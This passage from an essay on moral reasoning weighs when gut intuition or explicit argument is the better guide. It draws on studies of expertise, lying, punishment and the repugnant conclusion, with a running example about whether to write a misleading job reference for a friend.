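Haidt's interviewers argued similarly about Julie and Mark. But someone can accept Bentham's argument and still condemn the siblings, because Bentham was arguing about what the law should punish, and an act can be wrong without deserving punishment.

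We can easily say whether intuition or argument was the better guide in these cases because hardly anyone now defends slavery, and few of Bentham's readers today would defend hanging. Bennett points out that nobody can find her own moral mistakes this way, because accepting a principle means thinking it is right. We need ways to tell whether intuition or argument is reliable before we know the answer.

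### Where intuition gets a chance to learn

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was famous for studying errors of intuition, and the psychologist Gary Klein for studying the skill of experienced people such as firefighters. In their 2009 paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they nevertheless agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and clear feedback.

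An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best moves still do better over time, so players can learn them from experience. But nobody can learn from experience to predict a particular company's share price many years ahead, because the available cues have almost no predictive value. Kahneman and Klein think medicine and firefighting are fairly regular. They also warn that feeling sure is a poor sign of being right.

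Moral choices meet these conditions to very different degrees. Someone who makes a tactless remark to a friend sees at once that he is hurt, and by adulthood she has seen this happen many times. Someone who helps to design a pension law makes few such choices and will never meet most of the people it affects. Writing a job reference falls in between. *Expertise*, a chapter of online teaching notes, observes that recruiters and admissions officers typically don't see how their choices turn out, and a person who writes references probably learns even less.

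These rough estimates show how much the conditions vary:

| What someone has to judge | Do the cues predict much? | How soon does she find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a remark will hurt a close friend | Yes | In seconds |
| Whether an old friend is hiding something | Fairly often | Sometimes within days |
| Whether a reference will mislead an employer | Perhaps | Almost never |
| Which law will be best for people in a hundred years | Very little | Never |

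The second condition is harder to apply to morality than to firefighting. A firefighter finds out whether the floor collapsed, but while Ruth can find out whether she hurt a friend, she can't observe whether she was right to hurt him. Much of the feedback people get on their moral judgements is praise and blame from their neighbours, which can be wrong even when it is prompt and clear. Twain recalled that as a schoolboy he had no aversion to slavery, because the newspapers never criticised it and the preachers told him that God approved. He wrote that a conscience "can be trained to approve any wild thing" if the training starts early.

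Huck had a different kind of training on the raft, where he got to know Jim and saw how Jim reacted to what he did. The prejudiced manager's feedback came almost entirely from colleagues who shared her prejudice. So to judge whether someone's moral intuition has had good feedback, we should ask whether the feedback came from the people her acts affect or only from people who shared her opinions.

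Greene's claim that good intuitions about unfamiliar problems would be a cognitive miracle rests on similar conditions. These conditions do not show that argument does better where intuition does badly, since events rarely correct an argument about the next century either. Argument does have one advantage in such cases, because other people can examine its steps without waiting for the outcome.

### Lying and punishing in a hurry

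If intuition works best with people we know or can at least picture, hurrying people should do less damage when a particular person stands to suffer. Research on lying provides some support for this. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) combined experiments in which people could gain by lying and some were pushed to rely on intuition. One analysis covered whether people lied (73 results, 12,711 people) and another how much they lied (50 results, 6,473 people).

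When the lie harmed only an abstract victim, such as whoever was paying for the experiment, people relying on intuition told bigger lies, and their odds of lying were about 46% higher. If half of people would lie after thinking about it, about 59% would lie on intuition. When the lie harmed a concrete person, relying on intuition made no significant difference.

Köbis and colleagues suggest that people have two intuitive pulls, one towards profiting from a lie and one towards not hurting somebody, and that the second appears only when there is a particular person to think of. This would explain why Ruth finds it easier to consider Tom's interests than those of the new employer, whom she has never met. But there were far fewer studies of concrete victims, and results varied a great deal between studies, so the lack of an effect there is weak evidence that none exists.

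Hurrying people can also make them less willing to enforce a moral norm. Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024), in *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, had people play 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gained 10 cents if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, that player lost 10 cents and the defector gained 20. After each round, a player could spend a few cents to take ten times as much from the other.

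In the first experiment, with 206 people, some players had to make each choice within five seconds. They were less likely to pay to punish someone who had defected while they cooperated, which supports the idea that people need time to overcome their reluctance to pay. But they also became more likely to punish whatever the other person had done, so part of the change may have been carelessness. The limit also removed very little thinking time, shortening the typical punishment decision from 3.5 seconds to 2.4.

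In the second experiment, 508 people either punished straight away or had to think for 30 seconds first. Those who waited punished defectors more. They also cooperated slightly less, so deliberation did not simply make them more moral. The third experiment helps to explain this. All 527 people waited 30 seconds, but some thought about whether the other player had behaved fairly and others about whether punishing would pay. Those thinking about fairness punished defectors more and cooperated more.

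The effects were small, and the other players were computer programs, though participants did not know that. Participants were also punishing someone who had just cost them 10 cents, so revenge may have motivated them as much as morality. Still, the third experiment shows that the effect of deliberation depends on what people deliberate about, which a comparison of fast and slow answers can't show. *When Are We More Ethical?* (Warner, Fortin and Melkonian, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion about the wider literature. Some studies find that reflection makes people more ethical and others find that intuition does, and the paper attributes the difference to features of the person and the situation.

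### The reputation of careful thought

People tend to assume that deliberation is better than intuition. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) reports eleven studies in which participants read short descriptions of people solving difficult problems, either by following their intuition or by thinking long and hard. Some descriptions also included how often the person was right.

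Participants rated the careful thinkers as better reasoners than the intuitive ones, even when the descriptions said both were equally accurate. In one study, participants could win £1 by betting correctly on who would solve a problem. 77% bet on the highly accurate careful thinker and 22% on the equally accurate intuitive one.

The preference for careful thinkers seems to be intuitive itself. Participants still favoured them when they had about six seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of crosses. With the hardest pattern and no information about accuracy, the careful thinker's lead was 1.9 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.8 when participants had time to think. Two versions of ChatGPT gave ratings much like people's.

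These studies did not use moral problems, and De Neys and Raoelison expect a different result for questions such as "Do you love me?", where a long pause is a bad sign. But if the preference extends to moral judgement, people benefit from rationalising. A colleague would probably think less of Ruth's judgement if she said she refused Tom because she had a bad feeling than if she recited her six lines, even if she made up the lines after refusing him. She may make the same mistake about herself and trust the refusal more once she has written the lines down.

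### Arguments that anyone could make

Some people distrust arguments for a better reason than laziness. In the essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described reading unorthodox theories of ancient history and being convinced by each one, then by its rebuttal, then by the reply to the rebuttal. He concluded that in a subject he did not know well, finding an argument convincing was hardly evidence that it was true, and that he would do better to keep the standard view.

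Suppose 10 out of 100 surprising claims are true. If clever people can make a convincing case for 80% of the true claims but only 20% of the false ones, Ruth will hear 8 convincing cases for true claims and 18 for false ones. A convincing argument then raises the chance that a claim is true from 10% to about 31%. But if they can make a convincing case for 80% of the false claims too, she will hear 8 for true claims and 72 for false ones, and the chance stays at 10%. How much an argument should move her therefore depends on how well she can tell good arguments from bad ones. She may have learned to do this from experience in one subject but not in another.

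Alexander showed a similar caution about moral philosophy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Alexander's response to a famous argument that philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. It has three premises:

1. A world gets better if everybody in it becomes happier and we also add people whose lives are worth living.
2. Of two worlds with the same number of people, one is better if its happiness is higher on average, higher in total and more equal.
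3. If one world is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Suppose that 100 units of happiness make a wonderful life, and 1 or 2 units make a life barely worth living.

| World | Who lives there | Average | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 billion at 100 | 100 | 500 |
| B | 5 billion at 101 and 995 billion at 1 | 1.5 | 1,500 |
| C | 1,000 billion at 2 | 2 | 2,000 |

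The first premise implies that B is better than A, and the second that C is better than B. The third implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than 5 billion wonderful lives. Alexander replied that he would refuse to follow principles to a terrible conclusion, and that he wasn't sure he wanted to play "the philosophy game" at all. He later accepted that he had been doing philosophy like everybody else.

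His refusal can be reasonable. The argument proves that we can't accept all three premises and still prefer A to C, but it does not show that we should accept C. Someone who is more certain that A is better than she is of any of the premises should conclude that one of them is false, even if she can't say which.

The problem is that anyone can give this reply. Carlsmith considers the policy of doing whatever seems intuitively reasonable in each case, and notes the objection that it "looks like the type of thing slaveholders could have said". An Englishman who read Bentham's essay in 1785 could have reasoned, as Alexander did, that the subject was new to him, that a clever writer can defend anything, and that nearly everyone he respected thought the opposite. He would then have gone on supporting hanging.

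One answer is to separate believing an argument from acting on it. A reader who could not refute Bentham could, without being convinced, become less sure that men should die for a harm nobody could identify. It also matters what action an argument supports. Huck reasoned that he should send a man back into slavery, whereas Bentham argued that the state should stop killing people. A person can reasonably demand a stronger argument for causing a grave and permanent harm than for ceasing to cause one, because she cannot undo the harm if the argument was wrong. This rule will not satisfy a utilitarian who thinks that allowing a harm is as bad as causing it, but it guards against the worst results of being misled by a clever argument.

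### Which gut feeling?

Telling people to trust their gut is also unhelpful unless we say which feeling we mean. It could be Ruth's reaction in the two seconds after she reads Tom's message, or the settled feeling she has after thinking about it for days and talking to a colleague. The first may depend on what she happened to read that morning or on what people she admires would like her to think, while her arguments have had time to shape the second. Two people can therefore disagree about whether to rely on judgement or reasoning even though both recommend thinking hard and then seeing how the matter looks.

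Anna Salamon, a writer on LessWrong, makes a related case in "Making Your Explicit Reasoning Trustworthy". She says people often avoid explicit reasoning because it has led them to strange conclusions, and recommends that they learn how far they can trust it instead of giving it up. People could write down their conclusions and later check how many were right. But this is easiest where feedback is already good. Ruth could record every argument she makes about references and still have nothing to check them against.

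A second objection is that an argument can only use considerations that somebody has put into words. Ruth may reason perfectly from six true premises and still reach the wrong conclusion because a seventh is missing, and an unexplained feeling may be her only clue that the argument is incomplete.

Reasoning also has to motivate people if they are to act on it. *Two arguments for not thinking about ethics (too much)*, a LessWrong post from 2014, argues that a formal moral theory is a crude summary of a person's feelings, and that someone who tries to live by one ends up with obligations they have no desire to fulfil. The author reports that giving up such questions helped to avert a burnout, but had only a few weeks of evidence for this. A reader commented that he had caught himself using calculations about the greater good to excuse himself from helping people. The calculations seemed impartial,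 but their results depended on how he had slept and what he had eaten for lunch.

### Finding out what a feeling noticed

Ruth can use several procedures to let intuition and argument correct each other when she considers Tom's request. The simplest is to find out what caused the bad vibe. She can imagine the case with one feature changed at a time and notice whether the feeling changes. This is better than asking herself directly, because she might invent an explanation, as Nisbett and Schachter's participants did.

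She imagines the same request written in a plain, serious tone, and feels a little better about it. She then imagines that Tom has already told the employer about the dismissal, and most of her reluctance disappears, so the reluctance is mainly about the deception. But she still feels slightly uneasy, and when she rereads the message she sees why. Tom mentions that he has already given the employer her name, so he was counting on her to say yes before he asked.

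Now she can judge each feature separately. The employer's trust is a good reason for reluctance. The breezy tone probably isn't, though it may be a sign of something that is. Tom's taking her answer for granted bears on how he is treating her, but not on whether the employer should know of the theft. If she had found that the feeling depended on something like an applicant's accent, she should have discounted it. This method relies on imagined reactions, which may differ from real ones, but it lets her test her explanation instead of accepting the first one that comes to mind.

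If she can't find the cause, Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest how much weight to give the feeling. Ruth has known Tom for years and has sometimes found out later what he was hiding, so an unexplained sense that he is holding something back deserves attention. She hasn't had the same chance to learn which references mislead employers. She could sensibly use her feeling to judge whether Tom has told her everything, and her argument to judge whether leaving out the theft would be wrong.

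### Making principles and verdicts fit

Ruth can also use reflective equilibrium, the method that Rawls described and Singer rejected. When a principle and a verdict conflict, she revises whichever she is less sure of. Carlsmith's example puts the case of the drowning child as three claims:

1. It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is acceptable to buy an expensive suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
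3. There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

Each of the three claims sounds plausible, but at most two can be true, so a consistent person's degrees of confidence in them can add up to no more than 200%. Suppose someone is 98% sure of the first, 80% sure of the second and 70% sure of the third. These add up to 248%, so she has to lower her confidence by at least 48 points in total. Logic doesn't determine how to divide the reduction among the claims. She will probably barely lower her confidence in the first and take most of the reduction from the other two, with the split depending on whether she can find a difference that matters. Singer and Greene would reject the second claim.

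The most serious objection is that someone can make a bad set of beliefs fit together. A slaveholder whose principles and verdicts agree has no conflict to resolve. Bennett's remedy is to keep one's sympathies sharp and let experience put pressure on one's principles. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and came to reject the old saying that it is sweet and right to die for one's country. One of his poems describes watching a man choke to death in a gas attack. But Bennett does not give sympathy "a blank cheque". He thinks the Allies were right to fight in the Second World War, and that a soldier horrified by particular incidents would have been right not to let them make him a pacifist. Principles also guide people when they are tired, angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for anyone.

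Carlsmith asks why a person who doesn't believe in moral truths should try to resolve conflicts among her moral intuitions. If her intuitions aren't evidence of anything, she could follow each one and ignore the conflicts. He finds two common answers inadequate: that she may happen to like consistency, and that other people could exploit inconsistent preferences to take her money. Bennett's point about bad moods offers a more practical answer, because a principle she settled on when she was thinking clearly can guide her when she isn't.

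Ruth also hires people. If she hired someone because of a glowing reference and then learned that it concealed a theft, she would be furious with whoever wrote it. That judgement conflicts with any inclination to write such a reference for Tom. She has to stop blaming the imagined writer, refuse Tom, or name a difference between the cases, and the only difference she can find is that Tom is her friend.

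### Shorter arguments and better habits

Errors accumulate along a chain of steps, so Ruth should shorten her argument where she can. Her first three lines establish that the reference would mislead the employer about something that matters. She could replace them by asking whether the employer would think she had misled him if he found out what she had left out. Most people can answer that at once, from long experience of being misled themselves. The shorter argument relies on intuition for a judgement that people have had a chance to learn from experience.

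She can also look for a second short argument that doesn't depend on the first. For example, if a theft came to light at the new firm, other employers might stop believing her references, and the honest people she recommends would suffer. If two arguments about a yes-or-no question are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right about 94% of the time when they agree. Both arguments come from Ruth and share some of her assumptions, so the gain will be smaller. It could help to get one of them from a colleague.

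Once she has reached a conclusion, she still has to act on it the next time a friend asks, when she may be busy and fond of him. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mencius gave advice on this to a king who had spared an ox because he couldn't bear its distress, yet neglected his subjects. Edward Slingerland, whom the LessWrong post quotes, explains that Mencius told the king to practise the respect and care he already felt for his own family, then extend them to other families and gradually outwards, rather than trying to argue him into caring. A commenter on the post suggests acting on feelings in the moment, but using cold reasoning over the years to train them.

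The post also uses Haidt's experience to show that arguments alone don't change habits. Singer's case for vegetarianism convinced Haidt as a student, but he changed his diet only after he saw a film of a slaughterhouse. This is only one case, and the footage in the lessons about meat had no detectable effect on students' opinions. Repetition is more likely to change habits than a single vivid experience.

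So Ruth might decide on a standard reply, that she will gladly describe what a friend does well if he tells the employer himself about anything serious. She sends it to Tom and to the next friend who asks, and after a few years she will probably feel uneasy about a misleading reference before she can say why. She should review the argument from time to time, especially if employers change how they use references, because trained reactions are slow to change, as participants in Shiffrin and Schneider's letter-search experiments found.
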